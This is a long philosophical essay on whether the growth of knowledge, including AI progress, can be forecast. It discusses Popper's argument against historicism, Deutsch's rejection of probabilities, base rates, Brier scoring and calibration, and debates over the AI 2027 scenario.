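# Can the growth of knowledge be forecast? The case for impossibility, the evidence, and how to decide without a forecast

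## What is said to be impossible, and the ideas needed to judge it

Knowledge grows when somebody creates an explanation, proof, design or method that nobody had before, as happened with vaccines, theorems and computer chips. Much of what happens to a society depends on what people discover and when. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) argued that nobody can predict later discoveries by scientific methods. The physicist David Deutsch has extended the argument to the probabilities that forecasters assign to future events, and some of their readers now use it against forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI).

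Those who say the growth of knowledge cannot be forecast argue that forecasting what AI systems will do in ten years means forecasting discoveries, because neither the methods for building those systems nor the results they will produce exist yet. Deutsch calls a claim to know such things prophecy, and he would apply the word to his own writing too. In *Against Bayesianism*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him about a passage on human immortality in one of his books. Deutsch replied that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a given number of years, he had prophesied and was wrong to do so.

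The other side answers that people forecast technology every day. Firms build factories for products still in testing, and investors put a price on drugs before the trials end. The blogger Scott Alexander even forecasts an AI breakthrough that nobody can yet describe. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the language model or deep learning itself within three to five years.

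### Four things a forecast can be about

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "forecast", which covers at least four kinds of claim. A content forecast gives the content of a future discovery or explains how a future invention will work. An occurrence forecast predicts whether a described result will be reached, but not how. A date forecast predicts when it will be reached. A quantity forecast predicts the value of an already defined measure, such as a price or a test score.

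A cancer vaccine can illustrate all four. Moderna and Merck developed the vaccine, called intismeran, for people who have had a melanoma surgically removed. *Promising Results for mRNA Cancer Vaccine from Moderna and Merck* (Park, 2026) describes how it works. Laboratory staff identify the mutations in a patient's tumour and encode them in messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. They give this RNA to the patient, whose immune system learns to recognise the tumour much as it would a virus. A doctor in 1950 could not have made that content forecast, because biologists identified messenger RNA only in 1961. To write the description, the doctor would first have had to discover messenger RNA and a good deal else.

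The same doctor could easily have made the occurrence forecast that some vaccine would one day keep melanoma from coming back. Every word of it made sense in 1950, and a trial could confirm it or fail to. In August 2026 Merck and Moderna announced that a trial with 1,137 patients had succeeded, though they gave no figures. The Reuters story in KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* reports that Moderna's chief executive, Stephane Bancel, expects the vaccine to go on sale in 2027.

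The quantities came in October, when Steinzor (2026) reported in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* that adding the vaccine to Merck's established drug Keytruda lowered the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were free of cancer, against 70% of those given Keytruda alone, or about one more cancer-free patient for every eight vaccinated. The number of deaths the vaccine will prevent each year is harder to forecast, because the 42% combines recurrences and deaths, and the total will also depend on the price, how many patients get the vaccine and whether it works in other cancers.

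In practice, it is possible to have one of the four kinds without another. People could learn from the August announcement that Moderna's trial had succeeded, but not how large the effect was. The company's shares nearly quadrupled after the announcement, then closed more than 17% down on the day the figures came out, although 42% was above the 40% that several analysts had said investors wanted.

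The timing of a forecast also matters. By 2026 the vaccine had been designed, an earlier trial had shown a 49% reduction in recurrence, and the steps to approval were familiar. Bancel's date therefore depends on very little undiscovered knowledge, whereas a date given in 1950 would have depended on half a century of undiscovered biology. Most everyday forecasts of technology resemble Bancel's, so their success does little to answer Deutsch. Alexander's odds resemble the doctor's.

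### Base rates

Alexander gets his odds from the spacing of past breakthroughs. This is an argument from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened before. The rule Alexander uses, Lindy's law, holds that something about which one knows nothing else will, as a middle estimate, last as long again as it has lasted already. In the version that fits his figures, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next is

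*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when Alexander wrote. Setting *t* to 9 gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years. It gives a 25% chance within three, because the chance of no such advance in that time is 9/12, or 75%. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. The calculation forecasts only the date of the next breakthrough, and nothing in it concerns how that breakthrough will work.

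The formula's weak point is the phrase "of a given kind". Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and the step-by-step reasoning that models gained in 2024. Counting from 1967 gives a middle estimate of 59 years, while counting from 2024 gives two years. The formula provides no way to choose between them, so the choice has to depend on a view of what sort of advance is missing.

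Deutsch would reject the whole procedure. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Deutsch answered that people should not use such numbers even to set priorities. He makes an exception when a good explanation supplies the probability. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand the orbits. He says nobody can estimate that chance for objects from outside the solar system.

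### Bounded quantities

Bounded quantities are much safer to forecast than others. A quantity is bounded if somebody has defined the measure in advance and if known constraints or the measure's own record set limits on its range or rate of change. One example is the number of people who catch a disease in an epidemic. It cannot exceed the number who are susceptible, and a forecaster who knows how fast the infection spreads and how quickly patients recover can say a good deal about the curve. Alexander uses this example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he recommends understanding the process behind a trend when possible and falling back on Lindy's law otherwise.

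A limit based only on past data is weaker. Alexander recounts that solar power has grown at a steady rate for years, while official forecasters kept expecting it to level off. Someone who had extended the trend would have beaten them without knowing which improvements in solar cells were coming. But Popper insisted on distinguishing trends from laws, which hold everywhere. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and nobody can tell from the chart alone when those conditions will change.

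A forecast can have bounds and still be uninformative. Saying that a test score will fall between 0 and 100%, for example, rules out no possible score. A quantity also has to be defined before it can be bounded. We can bound "the score on this test in 2028", but to bound "how capable AI will be in 2028" we would first have to say what to measure.

### Conditions, and two senses of "impossible"

A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens, Y will happen", while an unconditional one has the form "Y will happen". Popper held that natural science deals mainly in the conditional kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which lets them add to their laws the statement that the necessary conditions hold. Popper thought modern society was none of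 these.

Even predictions in astronomy are conditional. Deutsch points out that a prediction of Mars's orbit will come true only if nothing intervenes, and that people might one day learn how to move the planet and have a reason to. He still regards the prediction as sound because it is backed by a good explanation, which is that human life would have to change enormously first. With the Earth's atmosphere, there is good reason to expect human intervention, since human knowledge is already changing it.

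Probabilities let a forecaster drop the "if" without pretending that the condition is certain:

P(Y) = P(Y if X) × P(X) + P(Y if not X) × P(not X).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vaccine has a 0.9 chance of approval in time, a 0.8 chance of launching in 2027 if it is approved in time, and no chance otherwise. The unconditional probability of a 2027 launch is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Forecasters make such calculations routinely, and they work as long as forecasters can name the conditions that matter. If the outcome depends on an invention that nobody has thought of, they can't name the condition. They can still set aside some probability for "something else", and the main disagreement between Deutsch and people who reason as Alexander does is whether the size of that probability can be more than a guess.

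Deutsch uses "impossible" to mean impossible in principle, because predicting the content of a discovery would already be making it. Better data and faster computers would not help. Forecasting can also be hard in practice, for reasons the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). People get better at forecasting by predicting, checking and adjusting, but a question about events many years away takes many years to check. Habits that work over a few months, such as expecting things to change more slowly than they seem to, may mislead forecasters over decades.

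The two claims require different evidence. A poor forecasting record on long-range questions is consistent with both, so it cannot establish the stronger one. An excellent record of forecasting prices does not count against the claim about content. Deutsch's extension of the argument would be weakened by a good record of forecasting whether and when people would reach results that nobody knew how to reach at the time of the forecast.

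### How to score a probability

A record of that kind needs a way to mark forecasts that come as probabilities. Meteorologists faced the problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that they had argued about verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries Brier's name is, for yes-or-no events, the average of

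(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the error is squared, forecasters always get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold. If an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.8 can expect an average score of 0.16, while one who rounds up to certainty can expect a worse score of 0.20.

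Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a well-calibrated forecaster says 0.75, the event should follow on about three quarters. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
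| 0.25 | 16 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |

Calibration is exact at 0.75 and worst at 0, where two of the eight events with a stated probability of zero happened anyway. The Brier score is 0.199. A forecaster who knew only the base rate, 30 events in 64, and always gave it as the forecast would have scored 0.249. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but useless, because they would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Good calibration alone is therefore not enough to show that forecasts are useful, and the natural benchmark is the score from always forecasting the base rate.

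One event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, one in five of the events they give a probability of 0.8 should fail to happen. This is one reason for the long-running argument over whether probabilities mean anything for events that will never repeat, such as people landing on Mars before 2050, an example from Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A partial answer is that a forecaster can build a record from hundreds of unrelated questions, none of which repeats. But a good score on elections and wars cannot show whether the forecaster would also be well calibrated on undiscovered technology.

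### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Well before Brier, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "risk" for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" (quoted by AIER, an American economic research institute). In the melanoma trial, about 30 of every 100 patients on Keytruda alone had died or were no longer free of cancer after two years. A doctor who tells the next such patient those odds is describing a risk in Knight's sense.

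Deep uncertainty, a term used by people who advise on decisions, is broader than Knight's uncertainty, which concerns only the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. It can therefore arise before anyone considers probabilities, when two well-informed people look at the same facts and disagree about what produces them. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the field, uses nearly the same definition and adds that such decisions often unfold over time, while the system responds to them.

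The vaccine has already produced a mild disagreement of this kind. Bancel told Park that it would make no scientific sense for the method to work in melanoma and fail in other tumours. Trung Huynh, an analyst at the bank RBC, became less hopeful about other cancers after reading the October data, because melanoma was supposed to be the easiest. They disagree about the model, and trials already under way in kidney, bladder and lung cancer should narrow their disagreement. The disagreement about AI is wider, and no trial is due to end it. Alexander thinks the best way to predict progress is to extend the present trend, while Deutsch denies that trends of this sort support any prediction. They would not even agree on whether the answer should be a probability.

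### What creates knowledge

Popper's argument applies to anything that makes new knowledge, including individual scientists, firms, whole societies and AI systems that do research. Firms count because no single person at Moderna or Merck could have produced the vaccine and the evidence that it works. Societies count because Deutsch includes moral and political ideas in knowledge, along with scientific ones. His example is the environmental movement that turned opinion against nuclear power, which nobody in 1900 could have allowed for in a forecast of energy use. AI systems count because language models have found mathematical proofs that nobody had before. Some of Deutsch's followers deny that such systems create explanations, but a new proof is new knowledge even if they are right.

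Popper argued that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, and concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge. A forecast of AI depends both on methods that researchers have yet to discover and on what the systems built with those methods will discover. Where AI systems do part of the research into AI, their discoveries also contribute to the methods used to build later systems.

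## The philosophical argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper set out his argument in a 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism is his name for the view that social science should predict history, and can do so by finding its underlying laws, patterns or trends. His leading example was Marxism, which had once attracted him. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, by the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, quotes an interview in which Popper called Marxism's reasoning a trap. He said that anyone who believed science had proved socialism inevitable felt bound to help bring it about, because resistance would only add to the deaths on the way.

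Popper had worked out the main ideas of the book by 1935. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, he later thought they showed that historicism was a poor method but didn't refute it. He offered the new argument as the refutation.

### Popper's five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
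2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no social science can do for history what theoretical physics does for the physical world.
5. Therefore historicism has an aim that nobody can achieve, and it collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon outrun its resources and starve. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx, who predicted a revolution against capitalism, supplied some of the new knowledge himself. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's faults and change their practices in time to avoid the revolution.

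Popper immediately added a limit. Economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and can test their theories by doing so. The argument rules out predictions of historical developments only "to the extent to which they may be influenced" by the growth of knowledge. So the more an outcome depends on things people have yet to find out, the more the argument counts against a forecast of it.

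The wording also has a gap, since step 1 concerns human knowledge and step 2 only scientific knowledge. McDonough uses the gap to defend Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who claimed to sense a culture's destiny by intuition and offered no scientific theory. But the gap is easy to close, because Popper's reason for step 2 applies to knowledge of any kind. McDonough says he does not need to show that intuitions like Spengler's exist, but unless somebody shows that they do, and that they come true, historicists gain little from the exception.

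### Why nobody can know a discovery in advance

Everything depends on step 2, which Popper found convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

- To predict the content of a discovery by scientific methods, a person must state that content correctly now and have good grounds for it.
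- A person who states something correctly and on good grounds already knows it.
- A future discovery is something that nobody knows yet.

It follows that nobody can use scientific methods to predict the content of a future discovery. The conclusion applies only to forecasts of content, because the premises are only about content. It also does not rule out lucky guesses. A novelist may describe a machine that engineers later build, and Popper's argument implies only that the novelist lacked the grounds to know it would work.

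Popper admitted that this short version is not a logical proof. His later book *The Open Universe* (1982) contains a formal proof about predictors that try to predict their own results.

In *Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, the philosopher David Gordon objects that Popper derives his conclusion from a definition. He compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will not know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, defining future knowledge as what nobody knows yet does not show that people will ever learn anything new. Gordon would bet that they will, and denies only that logic proves it.

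Popper could have accepted most of this, since his own sentence begins with "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge". But he must give up the claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", because we can learn only from experience that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering. Gordon's objection also implies that when somebody correctly forecasts, on good grounds, what people will later accept, what they forecast no longer counts as future knowledge in Popper's sense. We therefore cannot use Popper's argument to identify in advance which forecasts will fail.

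Philosophers have continued to debate the preface. In 1978 Peter Urbach asked, in the title of a paper, whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. In 2004 Eerik Lagerspetz defended the preface's argument against some of its critics but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. That conclusion is understandable, because the premise that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events is itself a general claim about the course of history.

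### The wheel and the tree

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *After Virtue* he imagines two people in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other has never heard of a wheel, so the first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle. The first speaker then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

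MacIntyre applied the lesson to any discovery that consists mainly of working out a radically new concept. Anyone who predicts such a discovery must explain the concept, and the first person to explain it has made the discovery. The argument does not cover the many inventions that combine familiar ideas.

The example is also persuasive partly because someone who can describe a wheel knows most of what is needed to make one. Few later inventions are like that. Gordon mentions that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They could describe what the device would do without saying how. MacIntyre's speaker could likewise have predicted, without the concept of a wheel, that one person would some day move a load that then took ten. The wheel would have fulfilled that forecast, but so would a boat, which makes it safer than a forecast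 about a particular invention.

MacIntyre's argument is harder to rebut when people would need a new concept even to ask the question. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave the example of swords, which the ancients knew well. They did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they had no concept of either. An Athenian could have predicted better swords, but not that people would one day measure a sword's conductivity, because that forecast would have made no sense to anyone in Athens.

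Rescher thought it easy to predict that scientists will make a certain discovery, but he thought nobody could foresee its nature. He connected this with a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how secure it is. Someone looking at a tree may be quite sure that it is 25 feet high, give or take 5 feet, virtually certain if the margin is 10 feet, and completely sure that it is between one inch and a hundred yards. The same trade-off applies to forecasts of science. Rescher was confident that future science would predict and control nature better than ours does, but just as confident that nobody could say how.

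This trade-off tempts forecasters to be vague, since they can always make a forecast safer by making it vaguer. Popper described historicists who did this. They admitted that their predictions lacked detail and precise dates, but maintained that the predictions' broad scope made up for it. A forecast that AI will transform society is also safe because it is vague. An occurrence forecast is useful only if it describes its result precisely enough for people to tell if the result has failed to arrive.

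### From influence to unpredictability

Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, step 3 does not strictly follow. Something unpredictable can influence an outcome strongly in some respects and hardly at all in others. Suppose that a feature of the future is

*y* = *a* + *kx*,

where *a* is the part settled by causes we already understand, *x* is the effect of unforeseen knowledge, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *k* measures how strongly this feature responds to it. A forecaster who knows nothing about *x* can still say that *y* will lie between *a* − *k* and *a* + *k*. If *k* is small, that is a good forecast.

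The number of sixty-year-olds in a country ten years from now depends mainly on how many fifty-year-olds live there today, so *k* is small. The medicines those people will take depend much more on discoveries. Step 1 implies that *k* is large for history as a whole, but not for every feature of history. A Popperian could answer that the formula assumes limits on *x*, and that nobody can know how large an effect an unconceived idea will have. This objection is serious when one invention could greatly change the quantity being forecast, as a cure for ageing would change the number of sixty-year-olds who reach a hundred. It is much weaker for a ten-year forecast of a quantity that discoveries have seldom changed.

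McDonough invents a case in which new knowledge does not change a person's behavior. A woman ruins each of her relationships just as it is about to succeed. In therapy she comes to understand that she fears intimacy, but she then gets engaged again and disappears a few days before the wedding. Someone who knew her history could have forecast this better than someone who trusted her new understanding.

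The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) also questioned step 1 in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, a review of Popper's book for *Partisan Review*. He agreed that knowledge had strongly influenced history, but argued that it did so only once a society had accepted it, which happened when it suited that society's needs and capabilities. He argued that people can observe those needs and capabilities and project the tendencies they see.

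Marcuse is right that a discovery takes time to have its effects, and that forecasters can predict much of what happens in the meantime. Analysts can already study the price and manufacture of the melanoma vaccine, for example. But a society's needs and capabilities also change when people take up new ideas, as happened when opinion turned against nuclear power. The tendencies Marcuse would project therefore depend partly on knowledge that nobody has yet.

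Gordon makes a simpler point about step 3. Even if nobody can know all the important developments to come, people may know some of them, and a Marxist can hold that the fall of capitalism is one. A Popperian would probably reply that a discovery could upset any forecast. But that is also true of the orbit of Mars, which Deutsch thinks astronomers can predict. So a critic of a forecast needs some reason to expect that new knowledge will interfere with it, and the reason will differ from one forecast to the next.

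### Occurrence, dates and quantities

A forecaster who does not know how a result will be reached may still have evidence that somebody will reach it. For example, the result may be consistent with all known laws of nature, many capable people may be working on it, and similar problems may have been solved before. Popper's argument shows only that this evidence cannot include the solution, and leaves open how strong the evidence is.

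Dates are usually harder to forecast, because the time a problem takes depends on how difficult the unknown solution turns out to be. It is still logically possible to know when a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. A company that runs a drug trial can often plan roughly when it will learn whether the drug works, because it already has the procedure that will produce the answer. When nobody has such a procedure, a date forecast has to rest on trends, analogies with past problems or the judgement of people in the field, which are much weaker grounds.

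Sometimes people can even give odds on what they will learn. Before tossing a coin, a person knows they will soon find out how it landed, and can put the chance of heads at one half. They can do this because they can list every possible answer. Deutsch argues that people can't give meaningful odds when the outcome depends on ideas nobody has had, because they have no such list.

Forecasting a quantity requires a way to measure it. Rescher pointed out that people can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered, because they know the size of the Earth and can compare what they have found with what is left. They can't estimate the amount of undiscovered knowledge this way, because nobody knows the total. So it makes little sense to forecast how much of science will be complete by 2050. A forecaster can sensibly predict the price of a solar panel in 2030, though, by extending the record of past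 prices.

Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, examined three arguments other than Popper's that society is unpredictable in principle. They appeal to the opacity of social systems, to chaos, and to a supposed disconnection in the laws that link individuals to whole societies. Lohse found that none succeeds when compared with what social scientists actually do. Social scientists aim to forecast roughly, and with a certain probability, how a social system will develop, and nobody expects them to predict exactly what an organisation will do on a given day.

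One of Lohse's examples is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of household live on a grid. A household moves only if more than, say, 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. These mild preferences reliably turn a random mixture into separate neighbourhoods. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can simulate the moves much faster than real families could make them, and so predict the pattern before it appears.

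The same approach does not work for discoveries. If a computer simulated a group of scientists in enough detail to reach their next theory, the theory would exist as soon as the simulation finished. The people who ran it would have made the discovery early, and they would have forecast only that the real scientists would make it too.

### Laws and trends

Masrani used Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future should weigh most when we decide how to do good. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the argument would also rule out planning for climate change. The damage from warming by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture, nuclear fusion and the ways people find to adapt, all of which depend on future knowledge. Yet few people think governments should therefore do nothing. Daniel concluded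 that forecasting climate and forecasting AI differ only in degree.

Masrani answered that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they rest on laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. Astronomers use the law of gravitation to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, by which warmer air can hold more water vapour. Trends can stop, but Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famines in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing exponentially and that no technical or social progress would intervene.

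A simple formula from climate science helps to separate what each of them has right. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

*S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀),

where *C*₀ is the starting concentration of the gas, *C* is the later one, and *S* is the warming that follows from a doubling. Physics supports the formula, although scientists still disagree about *S*. But *C* depends on what people will burn, and so on what they will invent and decide. A forecast of the warming that follows from a given *C* is conditional and has laws behind it. An unconditional forecast of the temperature in 2100 needs a value for *C* as well, and here Daniel's comparison holds.

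Masrani accepts part of this. He regards many detailed climate projections for eighty or a hundred years ahead as practically meaningless. He also cites a 2008 survey, reported by the statistician Nate Silver, in which only 19% of climate scientists thought computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

Daniel's AI example was that, if Moore's law continued, in a certain number of years a certain sum would buy as much computing power as a human brain has. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Popper's limit allows Daniel's statement because it is conditional. To turn it into a forecast of what AI systems will do, a forecaster must assume that the trend will last and that enough computing power will produce human abilities. No law supports either assumption, which is a real difference from the greenhouse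 effect and a good reason to trust the AI forecast less.

The argument does not justify Masrani's stronger claim that some predictions are completely nonsensical, such as "we will have AGI in the next 50 years." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Once somebody has defined that ability precisely enough, people can check whether AI achieved it by the deadline. The prediction may be poorly supported, but neither Popper nor MacIntyre has shown that such a statement is nonsense.

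Popper thought the historicists' central mistake was to treat a trend as though it depended on no conditions, which left them unable to imagine what would end it. He did not rule out using trends, and Masrani also allows people to extend them, provided they do not extend them arbitrarily far. A forecaster can meet Popper's complaint by stating the conditions that keep a trend going and regularly checking whether they still hold.

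### Can anyone predict what people will do?

Popper's admirers disagree about how much prediction he ruled out. Brett Hall, whose podcast explains Deutsch's ideas, wrote in a Twitter exchange that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani replied to him in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* (2023).

They were arguing about the economist Javier Milei, whom Argentines had just elected president. Milei belongs to the Austrian school of economics, many of whose followers distrust national statistics. Masrani proposed to treat the election as an experiment, in which he would change his mind about the school if a list of published indicators improved over four years. An Austrian-school friend told him that a fall in output per person would not be evidence for or against the school, and Hall denied that anyone could say what results to expect when people are involved.

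Masrani's textual case against Hall is strong. Step 3 concerns the future course of human history, which is much narrower than everything people do. In the same book, Popper gave examples of social predictions he considered legitimate, such as that a government cannot put tariffs on farm goods and also lower the cost of living, and that nobody can make a revolution without causing a reaction.

Milei made a prediction of each sort. He forecast that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a strong recovery in confidence, inflation would rise to about 150%, or in a worse case to about 450%. He stated the conditions, and people can check the forecast. He also predicted, without giving a date, that technical progress would bring an economic "singularity" of radical abundance. Masrani counts that prediction among those Popper's argument rules out.

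Masrani also argues that Hall's view would undermine Popper's politics. Popper held that good institutions make it easy to detect bad policies and to remove bad rulers without violence. To detect a bad policy, people have to compare what happened with what they expected, and they can't do that if they can have no grounds for expecting anything.

Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that additions to scientific knowledge should have to pass tests of predictive success. By that standard, Hall's position would leave little room for any science of society. Popper would probably have agreed, because he thought that explaining, predicting and testing share the same logical structure and differ only in what a scientist treats as the problem.

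Another of Masrani's arguments is less successful. He writes that if every prediction about people were bound to be wrong, one could reverse each prediction and be right, which is a contradiction. But Hall could avoid this contradiction by claiming only that nobody has good grounds for such predictions, even when they come true.

A more modest version of Hall's claim still holds. Masrani predicts that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent, and the prediction is safe because the landlord is unlikely to have a new idea about unpaid rent. But when people work on a problem they have not solved before, as scientists and inventors do, their next step may depend on an idea that none of them has had yet.

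### The argument against AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Hall criticised it in a series of videos, and other readers of Deutsch have repeated his arguments. They argue that the scenario is prophecy, despite its numbers, because it extends present trends into a future that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. They also object to the defence that only the timing may be wrong, because it treats the outcome as inevitable.

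*AI 2027* gives dates, so people can compare its claims with events, and a missed date should lower confidence in the reasoning that produced it. The complaint about timing would be fair if its forecasters moved the date after every miss and never questioned the outcome. Marxists did something similar when the revolution came to largely feudal Russia, where their theory had not predicted it. McDonough recounts that some attributed the exception to Lenin's genius.

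The broader charge conflates different kinds of forecast. Popper's argument would apply to a scenario that described in detail how a future AI method would work and claimed to know that it would work. It does not exclude quantity forecasts, such as how much computing power a company will have in 2027, or dated occurrence forecasts, such as a claim that AI systems will be better than people at a defined task by a certain month. These forecasts may be badly wrong, but anyone who wants to show that has to examine the evidence for them.

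The critics also face a dilemma over whether AI systems create knowledge. Many say that today's language models do not, because they only recombine their training data. If that is right, Popper's argument does not apply to what the models do, though it still applies to the researchers who build them, since nobody can describe the methods those researchers will invent. But a forecast based on larger versions of existing systems does not depend on new ideas. The critics believe that making the models larger will never produce a creative mind. They may be right, but their belief is about how existing methods work, and the claim that knowledge is unpredictable does not support it.

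If AI systems do create knowledge, as their new proofs suggest, nobody can know what they will discover. This counts against *AI 2027* wherever its story depends on particular discoveries, and equally against the critics' own, often confident expectations. Some critics write that the future will bring steady improvement without catastrophe or paradise, and that AI will cause no long-term unemployment.

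Some also argue that a mind more intelligent than ours would have better morals, and so would understand why it should not exterminate us. They are predicting what such a mind would conclude about ethics. If its moral knowledge would go beyond ours, as they suppose, they are predicting the content of knowledge that nobody yet has.

The critics could fall back on conditional claims, which Popper's limit allows. They already make one such claim, that AI systems will not become creative persons without a breakthrough in our understanding of minds. But this reassures only people who also believe that no such breakthrough will come soon. That belief is a forecast about when people will make a discovery, and to support it the critics would need the same kinds of evidence that they reject in *AI 2027*.

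## Whether probabilities can be given for what nobody has conceived

Popper's argument allows a forecaster to say, "I don't know how anyone will cure this disease, but I give it a 30% chance by 2040." Deutsch rules out even this kind of forecast in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he writes that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" of anything that the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect. Zender quotes the sentence in *The Unknowable Future* and adds that people in 1900 did not consider nuclear power or the internet unlikely, because they had never conceived of either.

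### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Even a prediction remains a conjecture, which people accept because its rivals have failed under criticism.

In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) retells one of Deutsch's examples. In the 1970s a friend argued that colour television would split society into those who could afford a set and those who could not, because the red phosphor needed europium, a rare element. Then engineers developed liquid-crystal displays, which did not need that phosphor. The friend could safely have said that sets of the existing design would stay scarce if europium did, but it was prophecy to assume that nobody would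 find another way to make red.

Deutsch thinks such errors lean towards pessimism, since people can often see a problem coming before anyone has thought of the solution. Commenters on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong discussion of a talk he gave in Oxford in 2011, objected that forecasters who know their estimates are too gloomy can correct them by assigning some probability to a solution being found. Deutsch could reply that they know only the direction of the error and not its size, but the direction is still information about the probabilities.

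Deutsch does not treat every forecast about people as prophecy. In the interview with Walker, he praised Andrei Amalrik's *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* Amalrik answered no, and Deutsch called the answer correct and "only five years out", crediting Amalrik's arguments about why the system could not last. So a dated forecast about millions of people can count as a prediction if a good explanation implies that they will not produce the knowledge that would upset it. The word "significantly" in Deutsch's sentence therefore requires a forecaster to judge how much new knowledge will matter before knowing what it is.

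### What the claim about probability needs

Popper's argument about content does not by itself lead to Deutsch's conclusion, because people often know a probability without knowing how the outcome will come about. A life insurer can estimate the chance that a customer will die within a year without knowing what the cause would be. To get from content to probability, Deutsch needs a further premise, such as this one:

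- Nobody has good grounds for the probability of an outcome without knowing the ways in which it could come about.

The insurer is a counterexample to the premise. Deutsch could amend it to allow for people who, like insurers, have a good explanation of why past frequencies will continue. The dispute would then be about whether anyone ever has such an explanation when the outcome depends on people creating knowledge.

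Deutsch's sentence concerns only the probabilities that good explanations supply, so he needs another premise to draw advice from it. Many forecasters use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence based on records, analogies and judgement. Deutsch rejects that use, but someone who accepts it could agree with his sentence and still estimate the odds of a cure.

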